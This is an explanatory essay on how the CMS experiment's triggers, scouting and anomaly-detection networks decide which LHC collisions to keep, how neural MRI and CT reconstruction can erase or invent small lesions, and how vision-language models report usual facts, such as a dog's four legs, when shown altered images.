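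Two further methods keep more events at the second stage. In "parking", CMS stores full events and processes them later, when it has spare computers. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) reports that one such campaign collected about 10 billion particles containing a bottom quark. In "scouting", CMS keeps many more events but saves only a summary of each, such as the energies and directions of the particles that the high-level trigger found. In 2018 the standard stream wrote about 1,000 events a second, which took up 1,000 megabytes, while the scouting stream wrote 5,000 events a second in 40 megabytes. By 2022 scouting wrote 30,000 events a second at around 7 kilobytes each.

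CMS first tried scouting in 2011. More intense beams had forced it to raise its thresholds for pairs of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, so it could no longer look for lighter particles that decay into jets. In *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS*, Simsek (2026) describes the events such particles produce as frequent but "individually unremarkable", standing out only in very large samples. Scouting has since allowed the first search at a proton collider for a particle of 20 to 60 times the proton's mass that decays into two tau leptons, which are also relatives of the electron.

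A scouting record holds only the values the software calculated, as if the ozone tapes had been saved without their light measurements. If the software misread an event, nobody can reconstruct it properly later.

Ordinary scouting also runs after level 1, so it cannot recover anything level 1 has rejected. CMS has started to test a version that takes data straight from the level-1 electronics at every crossing, whether or not the trigger accepts the event. The records are about 10,000 times smaller than normal ones. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026) uses them to look for slow, heavy particles. The muon trigger is designed for particles that cross all the muon layers within one 25-nanosecond window. Light covers the three metres between the first and last layers in 10 nanoseconds, but a particle at a fifth of that speed takes 50, so its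 hits fall into different crossings and the trigger does not combine them. The standard single-muon trigger has zero efficiency for particles slower than about half the speed of light.

The new records let the team join the hits afterwards. Storage limits meant keeping only one beam orbit in 15, so the search covered the equivalent of 3.7 inverse femtobarns of data (a measure of the number of collisions) out of about 55 delivered. It found no sign of slow particles, but it showed that physicists can search a region where the normal trigger could detect nothing, provided someone has first thought of joining hits from different crossings.

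### Triggers that learn what is ordinary

CMS now also runs two triggers that have no particular particle as their target. Both use an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. CMS trains the networks on Zero Bias data, so they become good at rebuilding ordinary collisions. An unusual collision doesn't fit the compression they have learned and comes back distorted. If $x_i$ are the input values and $x_i'$ the rebuilt ones, the distortion gives an anomaly score:

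$$A = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

AXOL1TL works on a short list of things that level 1 has already identified. In the version that *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) describes, the list holds up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing momentum. The 2024 version saved time by leaving out the rebuilding half of the network. It could do this because AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, which describes each compressed number by a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. During training, a penalty pulls these towards a standard bell curve:

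$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

The penalty is smallest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. Ordinary collisions therefore have means near zero, so the sum of the $\mu_j^2$ can serve alone as the score. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version, from 2025, went back to the rebuilding error. At the same rate, it caught more events than the fourth version did for most kinds of simulated new physics.

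The second trigger, CICADA, uses a map of the energy in the calorimeter from before level 1 has identified any particles. Its autoencoder is too large for the trigger's electronics, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score. CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports a calculation time of 50 to 80 nanoseconds for the two triggers.

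CMS sets each network's threshold to select events at a rate it can handle, so an "anomaly" is an event with one of the highest scores rather than one that meets an absolute standard. In 2023 tests, CMS considered rates of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 events a second. According to Vami, events selected only by these triggers made up less than 1% of level 1's output in 2024. ATLAS has been more cautious with GELATO, its first anomaly trigger. According to Giacalone, GELATO currently selects one event a second at level 1 and one every ten seconds after the second stage, with targets of 500 and 10 a second.

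The CMS Collaboration has published counts for 2024, from which the shares can be calculated. "Unique" events are those that no other level-1 trigger selected.

| Trigger and threshold | Events selected (millions) | Unique events (millions) | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 | 738 | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 | 318 | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 | 48 | 5% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 | 2.2 | 17% |
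| CICADA, tight | 6.5 | 0.7 | 10% |
| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 | 3.5 | 26% |

Without AXOL1TL, the 738 million events would have been lost permanently. Many of the unique events lie below the energy thresholds of the conventional triggers. CICADA's numbers are small because it collected data for a much shorter time. Its "very tight" setting ran for longer than its other two, which may be why that setting doesn't fit the pattern.

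### What a high score is worth

The AXOL1TL rows also show a weakness, which is that the unique share falls from 17% to 5% as the threshold rises, so conventional triggers also selected 95% of the events that the network scores highest. According to the CMS Collaboration, both networks tend to give higher scores to events with many particles, a lot of energy or a large momentum imbalance. Physicists have been writing triggers for such events since the beginning. A high score means that an event is unlike the training data, not necessarily that it is interesting. A change in the detector's response or in the number of simultaneous collisions can also shift the scores, so CMS has to monitor the networks and retrain them from time to time.

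CMS defends the networks by pointing to pairs of muons in the events that AXOL1TL selected. When physicists plot the combined mass of each pair, two known particles stand out, the J/ψ and the Z boson, and the rarer Z stands out more strongly than in Zero Bias data. Nobody had designed the network to find either particle. This is decent evidence that the score tracks something physical and not just faults. It is weaker evidence about new physics, because conventional triggers were already good at finding energetic pairs of muons.

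The network can also give new physics a low anomaly score. Quinnan (2024) noted that AXOL1TL selected fewer events with two energetic jets, because they are too common at level 1 to count as anomalous. A new particle that decays into two plain jets would be hard to distinguish from these events. The triggers are also limited by their inputs. AXOL1TL scores the particles on level 1's list, so it can't detect a slow particle whose hits level 1 never combined into a muon. CICADA avoids that list but uses only the calorimeter, so it can't detect a shower in the muon chambers. However, CMS added these triggers to its 141 existing level-1 algorithms without replacing any safeguard. Scouting covers the common, unremarkable events that an anomaly score is bound to miss, and the hit-counting trigger covers the showers.

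Physicists rarely learn anything from a single collision. They usually plot the masses of many candidate particles and look for a bump on the smooth curve they expect from known processes. A harder objection, then, is that if a learned score happens to favour certain masses, the selection can distort the curve and might even create a false bump.

Vami describes several answers, all from a search of stored CMS data for unusual jets. One method adjusts the score threshold at each mass so that the selection preserves the shape of the curve. The team also ran injection tests, in which they added simulated signals of different strengths to simulated data and repeated the whole analysis, including the training. All five anomaly methods beat a search that made no selection on the jets, but none matched a search designed for the particular signal. However, a selection tuned for jets with two cores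 did worse than no selection when the jets had three.

The team then tested one approach on real data by treating the top quark as if it were unknown. The network detected it without any labels, at a significance above ten standard deviations. The physicists could work out that the object had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three cores by checking which inputs most affected the score. This is good evidence against the worry that nobody would be able to tell what an anomaly was.

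These tests used stored events, so analysts can retrain a network and try again. A trigger's decision on each event is final, and its network changes from year to year. But CMS can run a software copy of each version on the Zero Bias sample and measure how it treats ordinary collisions at every mass. If this random sample is large enough, the measurements should allow CMS to correct for distortion, which is a good reason to keep collecting it. CMS has only 4 microseconds to decide, so it can't ask an expert whether an odd event is worth keeping, as astronomers can with odd objects in their archives.

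### Has the trigger lost a discovery?

Nobody knows of a discovery that the LHC's triggers have lost. The experiments have found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, and searches covering former blind spots have found none either. The slow-particle search found no excess, Simsek reports no significant deviations in the scouting and parking data, and none of the five anomaly methods found anything above three standard deviations in the stored jets.

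This is some evidence against a large loss, because if the old triggers had been discarding a new particle that the collider produced often, the newer ones should have started to collect it. It is weak evidence about very rare particles or signatures that still have no trigger, and nobody can check the discarded collisions. The CMS Collaboration draws no conclusions yet about new physics from its anomaly triggers, which would require a full statistical analysis of the events they collected, including the 738 million that only AXOL1TL selected.

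## Medical scans reconstructed by neural networks

A fast MRI scan saves time by skipping some measurements, unlike the LHC's triggers, which discard collisions that the detectors have already measured. Software estimates the missing data using prior assumptions about what bodies look like. Patients spend less time in the scanner, and hospitals can shorten their waiting lists. Haller et al. (2025) report in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that commercial neural-network tools typically make scans two to four times as fast.

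### Two pixels and one measurement

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies rather than individual pixels. Each measurement is a weighted sum over the whole slice of the body. If a slice had only two pixels, its two frequencies would be the sum of the pixels and the difference between them. A full scan would measure both, and a scan twice as fast would measure only the sum.

Suppose a scanner measures the sum of two pixels but not their difference, and the sum is 10. The network was trained only on images of healthy people, whose pixels are always (5, 5), but this patient has a lesion and the true pixels are (10, 0). Both pairs sum to 10, so the network returns (5, 5) and the lesion is missing from the image. Measuring the difference between the pixels would have revealed it.

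Adding scans of sick patients to the training data hardly helps here, because the input contains no sign of the lesion. If one training image in 1,000 shows the lesion, a network that minimises its average squared error returns the average of all the images that fit the measurement, which is (5.005, 4.995). The weather networks did better on severe cyclones when their training included similar storms, but their input contained signs that a storm was strengthening.

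Real scans are less extreme. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 256 × 256 pixel image, which has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that takes 16,384 measurements. A lesion changes nearly every frequency slightly, so the measurements almost always contain some trace of it. Whether the lesion appears in the reconstructed image then depends on how strong the trace is compared with the noise and how rare the lesion is.

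Suppose the two-pixel scanner also picks up a faint trace of the difference, and the prior probability of a lesion is still one in 1,000. If the trace is as large as one standard deviation of the noise, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a lesion from 0.1% to less than 0.2%, and the network's best answer is still about (5.01, 4.99). If the trace is four standard deviations, the probability rises to 75% and the network returns (8.7, 1.3), which shows the lesion at three quarters of its true contrast. The reconstruction therefore usually keeps large, bright lesions but may lose small, faint ones.

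### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

The "kernel" in Gottschling and colleagues' title is the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements unchanged. In the two-pixel scan, adding (5, −5) is one such change. Their theorems also cover changes that barely affect the measurements.

Write $A$ for the scan and $\Psi$ for the reconstruction. Take two images $x$ and $x'$, one with a lesion and one without, whose measurements differ by no more than a small amount $\eta$. If the reconstruction gets both images right to within $\eta$, its two outputs must be nearly as far apart as the images themselves, so

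$$\frac{\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|}{\|Ax-Ax'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\eta}$$

The two images in the example are about 7.1 units apart. With $\eta = 0.1$, the reconstruction has to magnify a tiny difference in its input almost 70 times. Noise as small as that input difference can then make a lesion appear or disappear. A reconstruction that doesn't magnify small differences is stable, but it gets at least one of the two images wrong.

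Reconstruction can also fail when a network is too accurate on one image, because it may transfer that image's details to another with nearly the same measurements. A network that reproduces a healthy slice perfectly may therefore leave the lesion out of a patient's scan, and one that has learned a particular lesion too well may add it to a healthy scan. Gottschling and colleagues show that such failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

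Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend this to reconstructions that look realistic and fit the measurements. They work out exactly when such a method will transfer a false detail. They also prove that the false detail can't be larger than the greatest distance between two realistic images that fit the same measurements, allowing for noise. In the two-pixel scan that distance is 7.1, so any single reconstruction must be wrong by at least half that, about 3.5, for either the patient or the healthy person.

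The theorems hold for both classical software and neural networks. They don't give the rate at which hospital scans lose lesions, because that depends on which frequencies a scanner skips and how strongly real lesions affect the ones it measures.

### Early tests and the scores that missed the problem

Antun and colleagues tested several networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019). They inserted small structures, such as letters, that the training images had not contained. The results ranged from complete removal to mild blurring, depending on the network. Letters don't look like tumours, but anyone can see whether they are still there. In another test, tiny changes to the input, chosen to do as much damage as possible, produced severe false patterns.

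Newer networks have the same weakness. Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, provoked false details with changes too small to see. They conclude that ordinary noise could easily do the same, but their test does not establish this, because an attack searches for the worst possible change, which random noise rarely produces. They also reproduce an example from earlier work in which a reconstruction removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The opposite error also occurs. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a case in which a learned reconstruction inserted cartilage damage into a joint scan.

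In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, organised by Facebook and New York University, six radiologists judged how well the leading reconstructions showed disease. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) reports that they found the images showed disease similarly well at four times normal scanning speed. Their opinions were mixed at eight times normal speed and in a track that tested the networks on unfamiliar data. The organisers' list of topics that still needed research included hallucinations and better ways of scoring images.

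Scoring was a problem because developers mostly judge a reconstruction by its average error. The usual score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where $M$ is the brightest possible value and MSE is the squared error averaged over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would lower this score by about 0.03 decibels, which corresponds to a rise of 0.7% in the average squared error. In a recent prostate study, going from threefold to sixfold acceleration lowered the score by 0.7 decibels, more than 20 times as much. Nobody who compared methods by this score would notice a missing stroke.

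Radiologists' assessments are a better test, but radiologists often disagree. Mai and colleagues put agreement among the fastMRI judges at 0.46 and 0.39 in two comparisons, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Of the 263 brain MRI studies in their review, only 18 clearly reported both an image score and a reader's assessment of the same data.

### Small lesions in recent studies

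In the last two years, researchers have counted individual lost lesions. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, studied FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which damaged spots in the brain's white matter look bright. Hospitals usually take these scans in thick slices to save time, but this blurs small lesions. Software can then reconstruct thinner slices.

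The researchers used detailed scans of 29 people, in which an expert had outlined 2,597 lesions. More than three quarters of the lesions were under 3 mm across. The researchers blurred the scans to imitate slices 3 mm and 5 mm thick, reconstructed them in several ways, and ran a lesion-detection program on the results. With the best network, the program missed 24% of the lesions it had found in the original scans when the slices were 3 mm thick, and 38% when they were 5 mm thick. Invented lesions were much less common.

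Most of that loss came from the thick slices rather than the network. Using the thick slices directly lost more small lesions than the network did, and so did simple interpolation, which draws a smooth curve from one slice to the next. The network removed a few lesions that were visible in the thick slices, but it recovered more than it removed.

A second network used a T1-weighted MRI scan, another type of scan of the same person, as a guide. It did no better than interpolation overall, probably because small lesions often look like the surrounding tissue on a T1-weighted scan. It also overestimated the total lesion volume by 54% at 5 mm. A doctor who tracked only the total would have overestimated the disease, even though many individual lesions were missing from the scan.

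These figures probably understate the loss, since the program had found only 44% of the smallest lesions in the original scans and the figures leave out any loss among the rest. Another program found only 12% of the smallest lesions in the originals, and its results hardly changed after reconstruction. Anyone using only that program might have concluded that thick slices were harmless. Tests with human readers can mislead in the same way, because they can't show whether a faster scan has lost lesions the readers would have missed anyway.

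There is less evidence about tools that hospitals already use. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study by Hakim et al. of Deep Resolve Boost, a product from the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers. The faster scans had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of them contained new artefacts. In two patients, marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. Haller et al. show the opposite error with a commercial tool that cut a brain scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds but made several small lesions fainter and easy to miss. They also describe a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which radiologists missed five on the fast images. Small, faint metastases were the most likely to be missed, though the study used an unusual scanning protocol.

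### Do classical methods do any better?

Defenders of learned reconstruction can point out that classical methods lose lesions too. Gottschling and colleagues include an example of a classical method missing a tumour. Haller et al. note that compressed sensing, an older way to reconstruct a scan from too few measurements, raised similar fears when it was new but is now routine.

The best direct comparison comes from computed tomography (CT), which makes images with X-rays. A lower dose is safer for the patient but gives a noisier image, so hospitals use software to remove the noise. For *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned 44 cancer patients three times in quick succession, at full dose and at about 54% and 36% of that dose. They processed every scan with both a conventional method and a neural network. Two radiologists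 then looked for lesions without knowing the dose or the method. The table shows the noise in the liver, measured in Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), and the share of the 233 lesions up to 10 mm across that at least one radiologist found.

| Dose | Noise, conventional | Noise, network | Small lesions found, conventional | Small lesions found, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.2 | 7.0 | 79% | 79% |
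| Medium | 13.5 | 8.1 | 56% | 55% |
| Low | 15.4 | 8.8 | 44% | 45% |

The two methods were practically equal at each dose, so the loss came from the lower dose. The network neither worsened the loss nor made up for it. A short delay before the low-dose scans, which left less contrast agent in the liver, may also have contributed slightly.

But the loss wasn't visible in the network's images. Its low-dose images had less noise than the conventional full-dose images, but radiologists found only 45% of the small lesions in them, compared with 79% in the full-dose images. With older software, radiologists could tell from the grain in an image that small lesions might be hidden. The network removed the grain without restoring the lesions. Zeller acknowledges a similar effect in MRI in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a guide published by Siemens Healthineers. Deep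 Resolve Boost tends to smooth regions that would otherwise be very noisy, and Zeller warns that this can mislead people trained on conventional images.

Learned reconstruction can also improve detection when it cleans up a scan without replacing measurements. *Deep learning reconstruction improves detection of focal liver lesions in hepatobiliary phase* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement in liver MRI scans of 53 patients. One team member worked for GE Healthcare, which makes scanners.

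### How many lesions a reader study needs

Many reader studies find that fast scans with learned reconstruction are as good as slow ones. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, four radiologists examined scans of 88 patients. They detected 98–100% of rotator cuff tears on scans taken at twice the normal speed and 95–98% at four times the normal speed. This is good evidence for rotator cuff tears, which are common and fairly large, but much weaker evidence for small or rare findings.

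In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced radiologists to read scans of 120 patients, made at normal speed and at simulated speeds three and six times as fast. The researchers measured performance as the probability that a reader gives a patient with significant cancer a higher score than one without it, which fell from 0.86 at normal speed to 0.82 at threefold speed and 0.80 at sixfold speed. They noted the downward trend but reported no statistically significant loss (p = 0.08). The radiologists rated the threefold images as sharper than the normal ones.

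Only 25 of the 120 patients had significant cancer, so the results for sixfold speed are compatible with anything from a true fall of 0.12 to a slight improvement. When the radiologists also had a second type of MRI scan at normal speed, they found 97% of the cancers regardless of the first scan's speed. The study therefore supports using the fast scan with a normal-speed scan of the second type more strongly than using it alone.

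If a method erases a fraction $p$ of lesions, the probability that a study with $n$ lesions includes no erased ones at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a reconstruction method erases one lesion in 20, a study of 25 lesions has a 28% chance of including no erased lesions. If the method erases one in 100, a study needs about 300 lesions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that was erased. The researchers would then still have to distinguish that erased lesion from the lesions that readers miss on ordinary scans.

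Collecting enough examples of a rare condition is impractical. If it affects one patient in 1,000, finding 300 examples would take 300,000 patients. Haller et al. collected 93 studies of certified tools, with 12,177 patients in all, which would include about a dozen examples if those patients were typical. Only 27 of the studies clearly had a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Mai and colleagues found that none of the named datasets used in their field covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain, which are among the most dangerous findings to miss.

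The CT study included enough small lesions to show that radiologists miss more of them at a lower dose, but even this study was too small to compare the two methods on the smallest ones. At low dose, the radiologists found 21 of the 64 lesions up to 5 mm across with the conventional method and 16 with the network. Of the 169 lesions between 5 and 10 mm, they found 81 with the conventional method and 89 with the network. These differences could easily be chance, or strong noise removal could be erasing the smallest lesions while helping with slightly larger ones.

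A study's choice of comparison can also hide the loss of lesions. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compares one learned method with another, so it can't reveal lesions that both remove. *AI-augmented reconstruction provides improved image quality and enables shorter breath-holds* reports no significant difference between fast and slow liver scans in the number of lesions readers found or the size of the smallest. But the number would stay the same if a reconstruction removed one lesion and invented another.

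Haller et al. think invented and vanished lesions are probably rare at the scan speeds recommended for clinical use. They may well be right, because scans at those speeds still contain a good deal of measured data. But they also say that hardly anyone has investigated the question, so their estimate is an expert guess. The equivalence studies don't measure how often these errors occur.

### Checking a reconstructed scan

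The most common safeguard is data consistency, which forces the reconstruction to agree with what the scanner measured. Deep Resolve Boost and the method in the prostate study both have such a constraint. In the two-pixel example, it would rule out (4, 4), because the sum is 8 instead of 10, but it would allow both (5, 5) and (10, 0). Mai and colleagues point out that in real scans, too, a consistency check can't detect any change that lies in the kernel.

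Uncertainty maps mark where a reconstructed image is uncertain. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends showing them, or maps of likely hallucinations, beside the image. A common way to make an uncertainty map is to have a generative network produce many images that fit the measurements and mark where they differ. If the two-pixel network was trained only on healthy people, every image it produces is (5, 5) and the map shows no uncertainty. If one training image in 1,000 had the lesion, there would still be about a 90% chance that 100 samples all looked healthy. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can also assign high confidence to a false detail.

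One proposed method measures how far apart two realistic images can be when both fit the same measurements. Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two pixels, and healthy tissue is (5, 5) while a lesion is (10, 0). Both images fit a reading of 10 but are 7.1 units apart, so the reconstruction could miss the lesion. The method looks for the largest distance, not how often each image occurs, so one example of the lesion is enough to reveal this risk, however rare the lesion is. The method needs a collection of realistic images to start from, and it can't reveal the risk for a disease that is missing from that collection.

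Taking more measurements is the surest remedy. In the two-pixel example, measuring the difference between the pixels would resolve the ambiguity, and in the study by Hakim et al., other images from the same examination showed that the marks were false. However, the extra scan has to be sensitive to the lesion, and T1-weighted scans were little help with small white-matter lesions. Someone also has to order the scan. A radiologist can see an invented lesion and check it, but when a real lesion has been erased, the tissue looks normal and there is no reason to order a second scan.

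Some tools work on the finished image instead of the raw measurements, and Haller et al. note that radiologists can then view the unprocessed image next to the enhanced one. This can reveal a lesion that the software smoothed away. Storing the raw measurements also helps, since a hospital can run different software on them later, as NASA did with its ozone tapes. That worked for NASA because its satellite had measured the light from the ozone hole. But if a fast scan skipped the frequencies that would have shown a lesion, the patient has to be scanned again.

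## Vision-language models and altered images of familiar things

Many vision-language models output "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has in a photograph, even though the image contains all the information needed to count them. A fast MRI scan, by contrast, may never measure the frequencies that would show a lesion.

A vision-language model is a program that can answer questions about pictures, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do when someone gives them a photo. In a common design, a network called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then predicts an answer from the picture and the question.

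That language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text in which dogs have four legs. This usually helps, because a dog with one leg hidden behind a bush still has four. An ideal answer would weigh what the picture shows against this prior expectation, as Bayes' rule does. Training a vision-language model to give likely answers pushes it towards something similar, although nobody programs it to do that calculation.

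Relying on the prior can be sensible. Five-legged dogs are so much rarer than miscounts that, after a quick look, "four" is the better answer even when the count is five. Relying on the prior does harm when a careful look was possible and the answer doesn't reflect one.

### The VLMBias test

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues built VLMBias to test whether models answer from the image or from prior knowledge when the two conflict. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

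For the animal images, an OpenAI model listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. People threw out images where the extra leg wasn't clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The researchers altered car and shoe logos in much the same way and used code to draw the other five kinds of image. One of these, the patterned grid, tests an expectation that comes from the picture itself. The number of circles or marks in each cell follows a pattern that appears nowhere on the internet, and a single cell breaks it.

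The table gives the average results for five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All date from the first half of 2025, so the scores apply to that generation of models. The image counts include three sizes of each picture.

| Domain | Alteration | Images | Correct answers | Usual but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2% | 94% |
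| Car and shoe logos | Changed points, circles, stripes or curves | 207 | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Correct answer reversed in half the images | 396 | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22% | 43% |

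On 66 unaltered images, all five models answered every question correctly. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact. Accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. The illusion task raises the overall average because it asks yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score 50%. The other six domains average 11.4%.

The wording of the questions can't explain the result. Vo and colleagues asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", neither of which names the species or suggests a number. They also asked whether this was "an animal with 4 legs", and asked similar yes-or-no questions in the other domains. The models were right about only 25% of the altered images, which is worse than guessing. When shown the normal and the altered animal side by side, the models reported a different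 number of legs in only 12% of pairs, also worse than guessing.

Four further experiments changed the picture or the instructions.

| Change | Average accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| None | 17.05% |
| Subject's name written above the picture | 12.56% |
| Instruction to use only what is visible | 18.92% |
| Request to double-check the answer | 19.75% |
| Background removed | 38.14% |

Double-checking helped so little because a model's second answer is hardly independent of its first. Across five runs of the whole test, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer to a question 93% of the time on average. Their stated confidence didn't warn of errors either, averaging 91% while 18% of their answers were correct.

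### Counting, eyesight or expectation

The perfect score on unaltered images doesn't show that the models can count, since a model that answered "four" for every dog without using the image would also score 100%. The wrong answers are better evidence of whether the models are counting. Someone who counts badly might say that a five-legged puma has three legs, or six, but fewer than 4% of the answers about animals were wrong in any way other than giving the animal's usual number of legs.

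Poor counting may still explain some of the errors, because a model that counts badly does best by giving the usual number. In one experiment, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so the model still miscounted after it had mostly stopped giving the usual answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61% with the same help, though answering "five" every time would have scored about 75%.

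Failure to detect visual details also explains some of the errors. The models' accuracy was 0.4% on car logos, which are small in the picture, and 18% on shoe logos. But tripling the width of the images raised overall accuracy by less than three points. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers from the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier was right 95% of the time, and 89% of the time with numbers from the last layer of the language model, yet the model itself answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. However, the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing along with the leg.

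Models that count by pointing provide evidence without that weakness. Moondream-2B, which is tiny by current standards, has a counting mode that marks the position of each object, and the researchers took the number of marks as its answer. It counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals, and Molmo-72B reached 90% when it pointed. The extra legs were therefore visible enough for a small model to find. Pointing does not always work, however, since Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

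Removing the background is the most direct test of the prior, because it makes the subject harder to recognise. It cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35% and more than doubled accuracy. For the animals, however, the researchers removed the background by cropping the picture to the legs, and some of the gain may have come from leaving the model less to search. Accuracy also stayed below 40%, so the prior can't be the only problem. The prior best explains which wrong answer the models give, while weak counting makes the prior more likely to determine the answer.

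### Too little attention to the part that matters

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on newer models in *CounterCount*, first posted in May and later expanded to include models from that summer. The study uses 554 pairs of realistic images, one normal and one altered, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts are small, so counting itself is easy. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number.

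The results also show that models can appear to count when they are recalling the answer. On altered images, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal images showed no such decline with larger numbers, presumably because the models could recall the answer.

The team blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which stayed sharp and the same size. This raised accuracy by 4.3 points, about a fifth of the gain in VLMBias from removing backgrounds. The two tests used different images and models. The blur may also have left much of the prior in place, since a model can still recognize a bird from a sharp feather. But the small gain also fits the suspicion that cropping helped the VLMBias models in some other way.

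The two studies seem to disagree about whether naming the subject affects accuracy. VLMBias scores fell when the subject's name appeared in the picture or the question, whereas replacing "parrot" with "animal" in CounterCount's questions changed almost nothing. But the effect of a name in the VLMBias questions varied widely. For two models, accuracy on chess pieces dropped from 27% to 9%, while accuracy on animals, already close to zero, didn't change. A name may add little when a realistic photo already makes the subject obvious.

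CounterCount's main new evidence is about attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when it chooses the next word. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts of an altered image 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 20%.

A correlation like this doesn't prove that low attention causes the errors, so the team increased the attention artificially. A model computes a score $z$ for each part of the image and weights the part in proportion to $e^{z}$. Adding $\log\alpha$ to the score gives

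$$e^{\,z+\log\alpha} = \alpha\,e^{z}$$

so $\alpha = 2$ doubles the weight of that part before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one. The researchers applied this to the counted parts, using masks and boxes that they had prepared for each image. Accuracy across 14 open models rose by 3.3 points on average, even though the team picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

Attention therefore has some causal effect, but the gap between normal and altered images was 42 points, so either low attention is a small part of the problem or this method of raising it is crude. Vo and colleagues found a case that points to the first possibility. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings in an Audi logo altered to have five instead of four, but still answered "4".

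### Playing cards and people in a hurry

People also see what they expect. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published an experiment in which they briefly showed playing cards to 28 students. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. Nearly all the students at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, for example by calling the black three of hearts a three of spades. Some saw a colour between red and black. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 for a trick card, and they failed to recognise about one trick card in ten even after a full second. Once they had recognised one trick card, they usually recognised the next one sooner.

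Vo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 78 people viewed their pictures of altered animals. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, 94% of answers were correct and 5% were the usual number. People who see a picture only briefly thus make the same kind of mistake as the models, but they make it much less often when they have slightly longer to look.

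Extra time helped the models less. Among models that reason in text before answering, accuracy on VLMBias rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. The models chose how long to reason, so some of that fall may be because they reasoned longer on harder questions. Reasoning in text also differs somewhat from looking at the picture again. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, it did so for only 30% of questions, and it got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall.

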